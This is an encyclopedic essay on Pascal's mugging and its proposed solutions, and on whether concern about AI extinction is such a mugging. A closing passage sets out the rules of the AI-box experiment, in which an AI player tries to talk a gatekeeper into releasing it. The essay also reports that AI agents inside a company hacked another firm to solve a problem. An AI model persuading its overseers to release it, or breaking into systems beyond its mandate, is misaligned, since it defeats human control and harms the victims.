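Yudkowsky thinks these numbers are too small to cause trouble. He would put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10^18, and then the offer is worth less than a day. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, let Pascal do something similar in a continuation of the dialogue. He refuses to name a probability before he has heard the reward, and instead offers a formula for the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss:

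1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

Multiplying this by x always gives less than a millionth of a day, so no single promise is worth the wallet.

The mugger answers by bringing in his boss, who says that for every promise of x days, another 2^x people from the Seventh Dimension are silently promising Pascal the same. If Pascal now adds up the expected value of all the promises he might receive, the total grows without limit, even after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is absurd. A steeper formula would solve the problem, but the mugger asks what reason Pascal has for adopting it, apart from wanting to keep his wallet. Pascal admits he has none. He can always find a prior that lets him refuse, but he also needs an independent reason to believe it.

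### Why the opposite possibility doesn't cancel the threat

The classic reply to Pascal's wager is that for every god who rewards believers, one can imagine another who admits only atheists to heaven. Since both rewards are infinite, Yudkowsky thought it easy to argue that they cancel out. Finite quantities cancel only if they are equal, so the mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* denies Pascal this reply when he says, "I assure you, my powers are strictly finite".

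*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) makes the reply less secure even against the wager, because it gives different infinite prospects different values. If heaven is worth kω, where ω is an infinite number, then a chance p of heaven is worth pkω, and doubling the chance doubles the value. Two gods would then cancel only if they were exactly equally probable and equally generous. This makes infinite gambles easier to compare, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to refuse one, because pkω is infinite however small p is.

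A similar reply is that the mugger might kill the people if he gets the money and spare them if he doesn't. This possibility would cancel out the threat only if the two probabilities matched with absurd precision. If both are about 10^-100 and differ by only 10^-200, multiplying that difference by 3^^^^3 still gives a number that dwarfs everything else in the victim's life. The probabilities are unlikely to match so well once the mugger has spoken, because people who threaten to do something do it slightly more often than people who don't. A victim who thinks muggers usually do the opposite of what they say has an overwhelming reason to keep the money, but her decision still depends entirely on a difference that nobody could measure.

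Hiller and Hasan defend a more careful version, which they call "many muggers". The mugger's reward stands out because he has just mentioned it, but there are countless unmentioned rewards, including some for keeping the wallet. For example, the next stranger could be a wizard who rewards people for keeping their money. They argue that Pascal may discount the mugger's offer as long as the unmentioned rewards are symmetrical with it. But the mugger's speech provides a little evidence for his own offer and none for the others. That breaks the symmetry unless the speech counts for exactly nothing or something on the other side outweighs it.

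One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that anyone who pays will soon meet more muggers. This is an excellent reason not to pay ordinary muggers, but a strict expected utility maximizer would accept the repeated losses, because even all the money on Earth is finite and worth very little compared with 3^^^^3 lives.

### The sum that never settles

The problem arises even without a mugger. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that an agent of the kind Yudkowsky described cannot work out the expected utility of anything it has not already tried.

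The agent in the proof puts numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. It considers every computable rule that fits its observations so far and gives each one a positive probability. These probabilities may shrink quickly as the rules become more complicated, but they must stay above a lower bound given by some computable function. The agent's utility function is also computable, and it is unbounded, so outcomes can be good or bad without limit. The expected utility of an act is a sum with one term for each rule. De Blanc showed that this sum does not converge, so it has no finite value.

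His proof starts with a numbered list of all programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces for the act in question. Every computable function falls below B infinitely often. If one didn't, somebody could write a program whose output always exceeded the limit set by the function, but that program would itself be on the list, which is a contradiction. Since the probabilities have a computable lower bound, infinitely many hypotheses have a utility that, ignoring the sign, is greater than one divided by their probability. Each of them adds or subtracts at least 1, so the sum can't converge.

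The agent therefore has no more reason to refuse the mugger than to pay him, and it can't make even ordinary choices, such as between tea and coffee. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If its utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. He suggested several ways to avoid this, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can compute. He thought the simplest may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the sum converges.

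In *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, Branwen (2009) divides the mugging into two problems. The agent may have a flaw in how it forms beliefs, which leads it to take the mugger too seriously. It also needs a way to handle real cases of low probability and high payoff. A better prior might solve only the first problem, and a different attitude to risk might solve only the second.

### Putting a ceiling on value

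If utility is bounded, the mugger eventually runs out of things to offer. Suppose the value of saving n lives is

n / (n + 10 billion).

Saving 10 billion lives is then worth 0.5, and no number of lives is worth more than 1. If the mugger names 3^^^^3 lives instead of a trillion, the value of the offer barely rises, and multiplying that value by a probability of 10^-16 gives almost zero.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann for a limit on utility. If utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there would be a prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even if losing meant something far worse. Aumann thought no prize could be that good.

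The ceiling has two drawbacks. Under the formula above, saving 10 billion people counts about half a million times less if 10 trillion others are already safe. Someone who follows the formula would also be strangely cautious when a lot is at stake, preferring to save 10 trillion people for certain rather than accept a 0.1% risk of failure to save a million times as many. This is because saving 10 trillion lives for certain is worth about 0.99900100, while a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number can't be worth more than 0.999.

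Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that a ceiling also makes the value of good deeds depend on unrelated things. Suppose someone could greatly improve the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. If wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, total value might already be close to its maximum, and her help would add almost nothing to it. They are even more sceptical about a lower limit, which is needed to answer a threat like the one in Yudkowsky's version. Another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because there have already been many.

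A high ceiling doesn't stop every mugger either. Suppose five dollars could otherwise save one thousandth of a life. Under the formula, the best conceivable outcome is worth 10 billion times as much as saving the first life, so the victim should pay any mugger whose chance of delivering it is better than one in ten trillion. A lower ceiling would protect her better, but it would also make her indifferent to real disasters sooner.

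Some people argue instead that value has no limit but reasonable people dislike risk. Beckstead and Thomas find that this doesn't help much. In ordinary expected utility theory, an aversion to risk strong enough to stop the mugger amounts to a ceiling on utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory adjusts the probabilities instead. For example, a cautious person might square them, so that a chance of 10^-16 counts as 10^-32. The mugger can overcome this by promising 10^34 happy days instead of 10^18.

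### Ignoring small chances

The oldest proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter. According to Beckstead and Thomas, the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. If the threshold is one in a million, Pascal can dismiss the mugger no matter how much the mugger offers.

One problem with ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose the devil offers someone an even chance of ten more happy years. Described as a single outcome, those years have a probability of one half. But they could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below one in a million, and someone who ignored outcomes that unlikely would see no value in the offer. If the length of someone's life depends on a real number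 drawn at random between 0 and 1, each exact number has a probability of zero, so every outcome falls below the threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best. Their "tail discounting" ignores a small fraction at each end, say the worst millionth and the best millionth, except to break ties. The result no longer depends on how anyone describes the outcomes. But they don't endorse tail discounting, because it makes tiny changes in probability near the threshold matter more than any difference in the prize.

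A trader can exploit this. Suppose somebody ignores chances below one in a million and owns a lottery ticket that pays a billion dollars if a coin lands heads and the ticket then wins a draw with odds of one in 700,000. The overall chance is one in 1.4 million, so he considers the ticket worthless and sells it to the trader for a cent. If the coin lands tails, he has gained a cent. If it lands heads, the chance rises to one in 700,000, which he doesn't ignore, and he gladly buys the ticket back for $400. He now has the ticket he started with but is $399.99 poorer. Tail discounting doesn't prevent this loss, since he would still consider $400 a bargain.

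He could avoid the loss by anticipating the second trade and judging the two together. But he would then have to know which risks to group together. A person who separately ignores each one-in-two-million risk of death might accept two million of them in a row for a dollar each, although she would more likely than not die. If she instead adds up all the risks in her life before comparing them with the threshold, she can ignore hardly any of them, and she has to consider offers like the mugger's again.

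### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the prior. If the mugger is telling the truth, the lives of X people depend on one person's decision. Only a few people out of X could ever be in that position, because most people must be among those affected rather than those deciding. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore put the chance that she is one of the deciders at roughly 1/X. This adjustment, called the leverage penalty, lowers the probability as fast as the stakes grow, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

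Unlike Pascal's formulas, the penalty has a justification that doesn't depend on wanting to keep one's wallet. But in *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who applies it literally. She refuses a mugger's offer to save a googolplex of lives, and she still refuses after he tears open the sky, shows her a vast image of himself at a keyboard, and offers to rearrange the planets. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, she would need about a googol bits of evidence, and her eyes can send her brain only about a million bits per second. She will therefore always find it more probable that her neurons have rearranged themselves by chance to produce a hallucination than that the mugger is telling the truth.

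A few days later, a colleague shows her some simple equations for dark energy that fit every observation. She calculates that if they are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. She rejects the equations as false because they would mean that people on Earth today, including her, could affect all those lives.

The penalty is much less damaging when the stakes are only as large as the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life and that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far determine whether it does. He puts the prior for this at about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and a person receives far more than that by looking around the room. The penalty blocks belief only when the stakes are so large that no human could receive enough evidence to overcome it.

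He also found that someone who accepts the penalty might still pay the mugger. Suppose the victim sees a hole open in the sky, which is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest. The chance that he will save X people then rises from 1/X to a billion divided by X, so paying five dollars saves an expected billion lives. X cancels out, so the victim's decision depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise, which seems about right. Yudkowsky is still uneasy because the victim pays while almost completely certain that the mugger is lying.

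Yudkowsky would respond to the hole by concluding that his prior had been wrong. If he had given something a probability of 10^-100 and then saw evidence that favoured it by 10^10 to 1, he would suspect that he had misjudged the original probability, rather than simply raise it to 10^-90. That is good advice for a human, but it is hard to turn into a rule, and Yudkowsky admits that this part of his proposal is "formally a tad underspecified".

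The leverage penalty also needs the older complexity penalty. If the chance of saving X lives were exactly 1/X for every X, each possible promise would be worth one life, and their sum would again be infinite. Yudkowsky thinks the sum should converge with both penalties. He had no better candidate for a prior, but he expected somebody to find holes in this one, possibly within an hour.

### Adjusting an estimate for its error

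Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a different correction in 2011. He was thinking of charities that claim to do enormous amounts of good on the basis of rough calculations. One should treat such a calculation as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior about how much good things usually do. In the simplest version, the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, and the estimate X has an error with standard deviation t. After combining them, one should expect

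X × s² / (s² + t²).

The result stays close to X when the estimate is precise, because t is small, and close to zero when the estimate is mostly guesswork. Suppose s is 1 and somebody claims an effect of 1,000, but so roughly that t is also 1,000. The adjusted figure is 1,000 divided by 1,000,001, or about 0.001. A claim of 10 with an error of 10 comes to about 0.1, a hundred times more. As long as the error grows along with the claim, a wilder claim is worth less. The penalty shrinks with better evidence, and an error of 1 would bring the claim of 1,000 to 500.

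The formula fits common experience quite well, since most people trust an advertisement less if it promises to cure every disease than if it promises to cure headaches. However, the result depends heavily on the bell curve, whose tails are very thin. A value more than ten standard deviations above the centre has a probability of less than one in 10^23, and beyond that point the probabilities fall much faster than the values rise.

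With a heavy-tailed prior, extreme values remain likely enough to affect the expected value. Suppose the chance of an effect larger than x falls only as one over the square root of x. An effect a hundred times larger is only ten times less likely, so it contributes ten times more to the expected value. A poor measurement can't rule such effects out, and the adjusted estimate may keep rising with the claim. Priors based on program length have even heavier tails, which is why de Blanc's sum doesn't converge. Karnofsky's formula works where we have good reason to think effects vary within a modest range, as we may for different ways of distributing medicine, but it can't establish that a stranger's claim to magic powers belongs in such a range.

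### Stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney would replace the rule of maximizing expected utility with a weaker one. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Nobody should choose a dominated option, and *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) proposes that this may be the only requirement of rational choice.

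Tarsney's rule looks far too weak because it seems to permit almost any degree of caution. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 lives on average, but it is less likely to save at least one, so it doesn't dominate the safe option and a person may choose either.

He answers that people who care about the total amount of value in the world never face a choice like this in isolation, because they are also unsure how many lives will go well regardless of what they choose. Suppose that each step of one life away from someone's best guess, up or down, is 10% less likely than the step before, so that her guess is typically wrong by nine or ten lives. The table gives the chance that the total, including the result of her choice, will exceed her guess by various amounts.

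| Total compared with the original guess | One life for certain | Even chance of three lives | 1-in-20 chance of a million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least −10 | 85.1% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| At least +1 | 52.6% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| At least +10 | 20.4% | 21.8% | 22.4% |

The even chance of three lives now beats the certain life in every row and at every other level, so it is dominant and she must take it. The chance of a million lives has a far higher expected value, but it does worse in the first two rows, so she may turn it down. With this much uncertainty, a gamble with less than a 10% chance of success cannot dominate the certain life, however large the prize. Tarsney's rule thus agrees with expected utility about the ordinary bet but lets people refuse the extravagant one without choosing an arbitrary threshold.

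The result depends on what she is uncertain about and how uncertain she is. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve, the even chance of three lives wouldn't dominate, because the tails would be too thin. If her uncertainty were wider, gambles with smaller chances would become compulsory. In examples like this one, the smallest chance that can make a gamble compulsory is roughly one divided by her typical error. Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10^16, so he would have to hand over his wallet if his typical error about the rest of the world were slightly more than 10^16 happy days. That is about 340 billion lives of eighty years each, and anyone who wonders how long humanity will last could easily be that uncertain. The rule protects people much better against Yudkowsky's mugger, whose story is far less probable.

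Tarsney concedes that it seems implausible at first that uncertainty about things you can't affect could change what you ought to do. He also claims only that paying the mugger is optional, not that it is irrational, which will disappoint people who feel sure that paying is a mistake.

### The devil's 50,000 offers

Each way out has an awkward consequence, and Beckstead and Thomas show that this is unavoidable. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. This seems an excellent trade. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that works less than one time in 10^21, and she dies that night.

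She can respond in only three ways. She can accept that the last ticket is the best, and so give up a certain good for a minuscule chance of a larger one. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as what the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson and others call fanaticism. She can insist that at some point an arbitrarily large improvement wasn't worth a slight additional risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or she can deny that "better than" is transitive, and hold that every ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

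Beckstead and Thomas don't examine the third response in depth and are not inclined to accept it. It certainly has a serious drawback, because a person who prefers each new ticket to the last, but the first ticket to the final one, would pay the devil to give her back the first ticket and then start trading again.

People who put a ceiling on value or ignore small chances accept timidity. They might defend it by saying that a prize can be so enormous that even a slight loss of probability is serious. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that a win usually saves 10,000, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. The new raffle is obviously better. A second change raises the usual result to 100,000 lives and lowers the rare one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a win usually saves 10^1003 lives, and one win in a hundred saves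 nobody. A theory that is timid about this raffle implies that the final version is no better than the original, although each change multiplied the usual result by ten and lowered the rare one by only one life.

The main argument for fanaticism is that its rivals have consequences like these. Wilkinson defended it in 2022, and anyone who agrees with him can keep ordinary expected value theory and accept each of the devil's trades because it raises expected value. But fanaticism has strange consequences too. The best known comes from the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2^n roubles if it has landed heads n times. The possible prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink, so the expected prize is infinite, and a fanatic who values roubles equally would pay any price to play. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal paid a million roubles and won four.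 Any prize the player wins is worth less to her than the game was before she played, so she should always want to give it back and play again.

Beckstead and Thomas show that similar conflicts arise for reckless theories in general, even those that don't use expected value. They also show that such theories rank any chance of an infinite reward above any finite reward that is certain, as in Pascal's original wager.

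Even slight confidence in fanaticism can also make fanatical choices hard to avoid. If a person is 99% sure that fanaticism is false and handles her remaining doubt by weighing each moral theory by its probability, the theory with the highest stakes will still tend to determine her choice. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that must choose between two rooms. The robot has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory, which rates the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% confidence in a theory of absolute duties, which rates them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room, even though the theory it is almost sure of favours the left. The paper suggests using the weighted median of the ratings instead. This prevents the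 unlikely theory from determining the choice, but a theory held with more than 50% confidence then always does, however high the stakes are under the others.

One can refuse the mugger without solving the devil's puzzle. The devil's tickets come with known probabilities, but the mugger's victim has to supply her own, and she may be able to justify a very low one. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* recommends this approach, which philosophers call dogmatic, as the most promising defence of keeping one's wallet. The paper acknowledges that a low prior won't eliminate every long shot and that evidence might one day overcome it. Someone who adopted Yudkowsky's two penalties could therefore be a complete fanatic and still refuse the mugger. But she would think it right to accept all 50,000 of the devil's offers, and would die that night as a result.

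## Whether concern about AI extinction is a Pascal's mugging

Some critics think warnings about AI extinction are a real case of Pascal's mugging. People who worry about AI say that a future superintelligence could kill everyone, and they ask for money to prevent this or for laws to restrict the technology, although nobody can check the claim in advance. To the critics, the superintelligence plays the same role in this argument as magic powers do in the mugger's.

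### The charge

At the end of 2011, Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute, was raising money on LessWrong. A post by Louie (2011) included the claim that humanity has "only one shot" at the transition to smarter machines, so the importance of the institute's work "cannot be overestimated". It also reminded readers that this was their last chance to make a tax-deductible donation that year. If the importance of the work literally cannot be overestimated, the work deserves funding however small its chance of success.

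Supporters of the Singularity Institute, who wanted Karnofsky's charity evaluator to recommend it, often told him that its goal mattered so much that a tiny probability of success was enough, even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) called this a form of Pascal's mugging and rejected it. The institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published an edited email exchange (MIRI, 2014) in which a mock dialogue sums up his outlook as "pretty good, seriously" beating "astronomically good, according to wild speculation".

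In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (2012) objected to the probabilities used in such arguments. A lottery ticket's low chance of winning can be calculated from the number of tickets printed, but he argued that when people give a catastrophe a low probability, it is almost always because their evidence is scarce or poor. He concluded that sceptics have no obligation to refute a half-plausible disaster that someone has invented, or to pay for protection against it.

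The charge is most serious when these complaints are combined. The stakes are so large that they outweigh any ordinary sacrifice, no experiment can settle the probability beforehand, and the person who supplies both numbers also wants something, sometimes more than money. Someone who thinks every human life is at stake will find it hard to call any measure excessive. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that in 2023 Yudkowsky proposed air strikes on data centres in countries that break limits on computing power.

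### Large stakes do not make a probability small

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, had already answered a similar charge. He argued that Pascal's wager fails because any particular God is very improbable and has equally improbable rivals, not because the reward is large. He thought that people who hear of a large reward are reminded of Pascal's wager and assume the probability must be tiny, without looking at the evidence. His main example was cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He thought it had a substantial chance of working.

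The same reply can be made about AI. Karnofsky noted that the best-known people at the institute agreed with him that "even a chance" was a bad argument. They did not need it, because they thought the danger was probable. Karnofsky also did not think the charge applied to all work against extinction, which he considered a promising cause for philanthropy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his later estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 50% and Yudkowsky's as above 95%. Both estimates may be badly wrong, but neither man is asking people to act on a chance as small as one in a quadrillion.

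Many people in the field give lower figures that are still far from tiny. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

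AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes the group's latest survey, published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and it analysed 1,580 responses. In December 2024 it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

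In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Extinction would be much worse, so its probability should be lower.

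Experts give higher probabilities when the question covers smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts repeatedly rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, so this finding is weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

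### Whether the surveys measure risk or opinion

There are no known cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, quoted by International Business Times Australia, he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

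The answers vary as one would expect if he is right. The individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* run from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another pioneer, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, although some of these people mean extinction and others a permanent loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey to an audience at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, probably in large part because they had chosen to attend an event about the danger.

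The survey's results also depend on how questions are worded. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues report that in the 2023 round, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. In the latest round, respondents expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. Portfolio reports that the team that ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap. People who answer like this probably don't have a settled probability for the survey to record.

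Some published figures are explicitly forecasts of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched the "rapid" scenario. After criticism, the institute stopped presenting this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Every expert could answer 23% while being certain that progress would be slow, if they also believed that 23% of their colleagues would misjudge it.

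*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median in the 2023 round and equal to their median in the latest one. The agreement with the latest round is poor evidence that the figure is correct, because language models learn from what people write, and people have written a great deal about a 10% chance of doom.

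Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. But the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods seem less robust than they are. Even if she is right, a survey with a perfect sample would measure only researchers' opinions.

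All this is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. But a bad estimate can be too low as well as too high, so this doesn't justify replacing 10% with something close to zero, as the charge of mugging requires. Even LeCun, who is among the most dismissive of the well-known experts, has an upper limit of 0.01%, which is a trillion times the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger.

Szabo could answer that Pascal's number was also a guess, and that a guess of 5% has no more authority than a guess of one in 10 quadrillion. The best response is to compare the evidence. The mugger offers only his word, while the case for AI risk rests partly on things that have happened. The Los Angeles Times reports, for example, that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Such an incident is more likely if capable AIs pursue their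 goals by means nobody wanted than if they don't, so it should raise the estimated risk somewhat.

An AI's ability to break into a company is only partial evidence that it could kill everyone, which is much harder, and other steps in the argument have weaker support. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses programs that test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at finding further changes, but cautions that such results don't by themselves demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". A reasonable person can look at this evidence and put the probability of extinction at 1% or 20%, but 10^-16 is much harder to justify.

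### One donor's share

A high risk of extinction doesn't mean that a donation is likely to prevent it. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a $1 billion programme would cut this risk by one hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%. The whole programme then has one chance in 2,000 of making the difference. A donor who gives $1,000 pays for a millionth of it, so her share of the reduction is

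0.05 × 0.01 × 10^-6 = 5 × 10^-10,

or one chance in two billion. That certainly sounds like a mugging. But if 8 billion people would otherwise die, her donation saves four lives on average, at $250 each. These numbers are invented, but they show that a minuscule probability can be worth acting on without any appeal to astronomical stakes.

Her chance is tiny mainly because she is paying for only a millionth of the programme. A voter's chance of deciding an election is tiny for the same reason, because she casts one vote among many. If that chance is one in ten million, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 300 million citizens, her vote is worth an average of $3,000 to the country. She will almost certainly not decide the election, but few people would call it a Pascal's mugging when a politician asks for her vote.

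Safety regulation works in a similar way. Suppose a rule adds a $10 part to each of ten million cars and prevents 100 deaths. Each part has a one in 100,000 chance of saving a life, but regulators judge the whole rule, which saves lives at $1 million each. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would ignore the $1,000 donation but not the $1 billion programme, even though the programme consists of a million such donations.

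The car rule is almost certain to save somebody, whereas the AI programme will probably achieve nothing even if every donor pays. Reactor safety is a closer comparison. An engineer who halves a one-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown also has a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing one, and most people would be glad she did it.

The engineer, however, can test her pumps and count how often they fail. Nobody can do this for the claim that $1 billion would remove one hundredth of the risk from AI, and I think this is the critics' strongest point. Karnofsky's main objections in 2012 concerned whether the institute's work would reduce the risk. He thought that even if the institute built an AI it believed to be safe, and 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the proof, the chance of disaster would exceed 90%. He also argued that the institute was steering people towards AIs that act on their own,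 when software that only gives advice, as Google Maps does, would be safer. He expected the institute's work to increase the risk, if it had any effect at all.

The possibility that a programme could raise the risk of extinction resembles the rival gods of Pascal's wager. A programme that is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it is worth nothing on average, whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Surveys about extinction can't help a donor judge whether a particular organisation is any good. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about the cause but doubted the institute to save their money for a better opportunity.

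### Ten quadrillion future people

So far the example has counted only people alive now. Many who work on extinction also count everyone who could live later, commonly estimated at ten quadrillion (10^16) people. The same $1,000 then saves five million lives on average instead of four. Even if the programme were a million times less effective, it would still save five lives. Counting future people therefore makes the donor's doubts about the programme almost irrelevant, which is the same feature people dislike in the mugger's argument.

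Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, shows how little else a mugger needs. In a pub, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He explains that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery also makes vaccines, and it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the one that would stop the plague. Pascal gives one chance in a billion to the plague and one in a million to the rest of the story. But he accepts published estimates that Earth could support ten quadrillion more lives, so the pint saves

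10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct later anyway, which reduces the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is still 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger says 200, apparently a slip), so Pascal buys the drink.

He could have pressed this objection harder. The ten quadrillion lives come from multiplying a billion people per century by ten million centuries. If humanity instead faces a 1% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last only about another hundred centuries, which would contain 100 billion lives. The pint is then worth about two days, and the $1,000 donation saves 50 future people instead of five million. The larger figures require the risk to fall to almost nothing and stay there. Someone who thinks the present is extremely dangerous may also be right that the risk will later fall,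 but that is a separate claim about the distant future and needs its own evidence.

The mugger then tells Pascal that every act will now present him with the same problem as the mugging, because everything he does has some minute effect on the chance of extinction. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put a future leader in an aggressive mood. He hopes that such possibilities cancel out, but as with the original mugger, they would have to do so exactly, because even the smallest difference would determine which shop he must choose.

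Balfour's story involves no magic, so one can't dismiss it by giving magic a very low prior. It is a problem for anyone who counts all future people equally and maximizes expected value without limit. If such a person counts the ten quadrillion future people in favor of donating to AI safety, she also has to count them when she chooses a shop and when she considers that the donation might backfire. The story shows that multiplying by the number of future people can't replace an estimate of what the donation would do, though it doesn't show that those people have no value.

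### A test for the reader

Anyone who suspects a mugging can redo the calculation twice, first counting only people who are alive now, then cutting the probability to a tenth in case whoever supplied it was too confident. The numbers above give the following results for a $1,000 donation.

| People counted | Lives saved at a 5% risk | Lives saved at a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive now | 4 ($250 each) | 0.4 ($2,500 each) |
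| 10^16 future people | 5 million | 500,000 |

The case still holds after both changes, since $2,500 per life is far cheaper than the car rule. But the first row assumes that the catastrophe happens while these people are alive, and the AI Impacts question that produced the 10% median didn't specify a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did consider dates, and its median expert gives a 1% chance, if AI progresses slowly, of a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. If the programme again removes a hundredth of the risk, $1,000 saves 0.08 lives, or one life per $12,500. If the probability is a tenth of that, the price rises to $125,000 per life, which is still well below the car rule's.

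Balfour's pint does worse. If we count only people alive today, £2 buys about four hours of one person's life, or 23 minutes after the tenfold cut. At 23 minutes, the price is £2.5 million per life, so car parts would be a better use of the money.

The AI programme can fail as well. If a donor thinks it is a thousand times less effective than the example assumes, she would pay $12.5 million per life on the panel's slow-progress figure, even before applying the tenfold cut. She should then give her money to something else.

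## The AI-box experiment: rules, results and what they show

The AI-box experiment has results because people have played it against real gatekeepers. Nobody can test Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's Mugging this way, and a donor can't test a programme against a superintelligence before she pays for it. People disagree, though, about how much the AI-box games prove.

### The claim and the rules

Yudkowsky's page of rules opens with a dialogue in which a sceptic says there is no chance that an AI could persuade him to release it, because he can always just say no. The experiment tests that claim. Two players, one acting as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, chat by text for at least two hours, and a gatekeeper who refuses to release the AI collects a small sum from the AI player.

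The rules favour the gatekeeper. He can argue, refuse to argue or drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking until the time is up. The AI player can lie and promise anything within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, since he has to decide freely to let it out.

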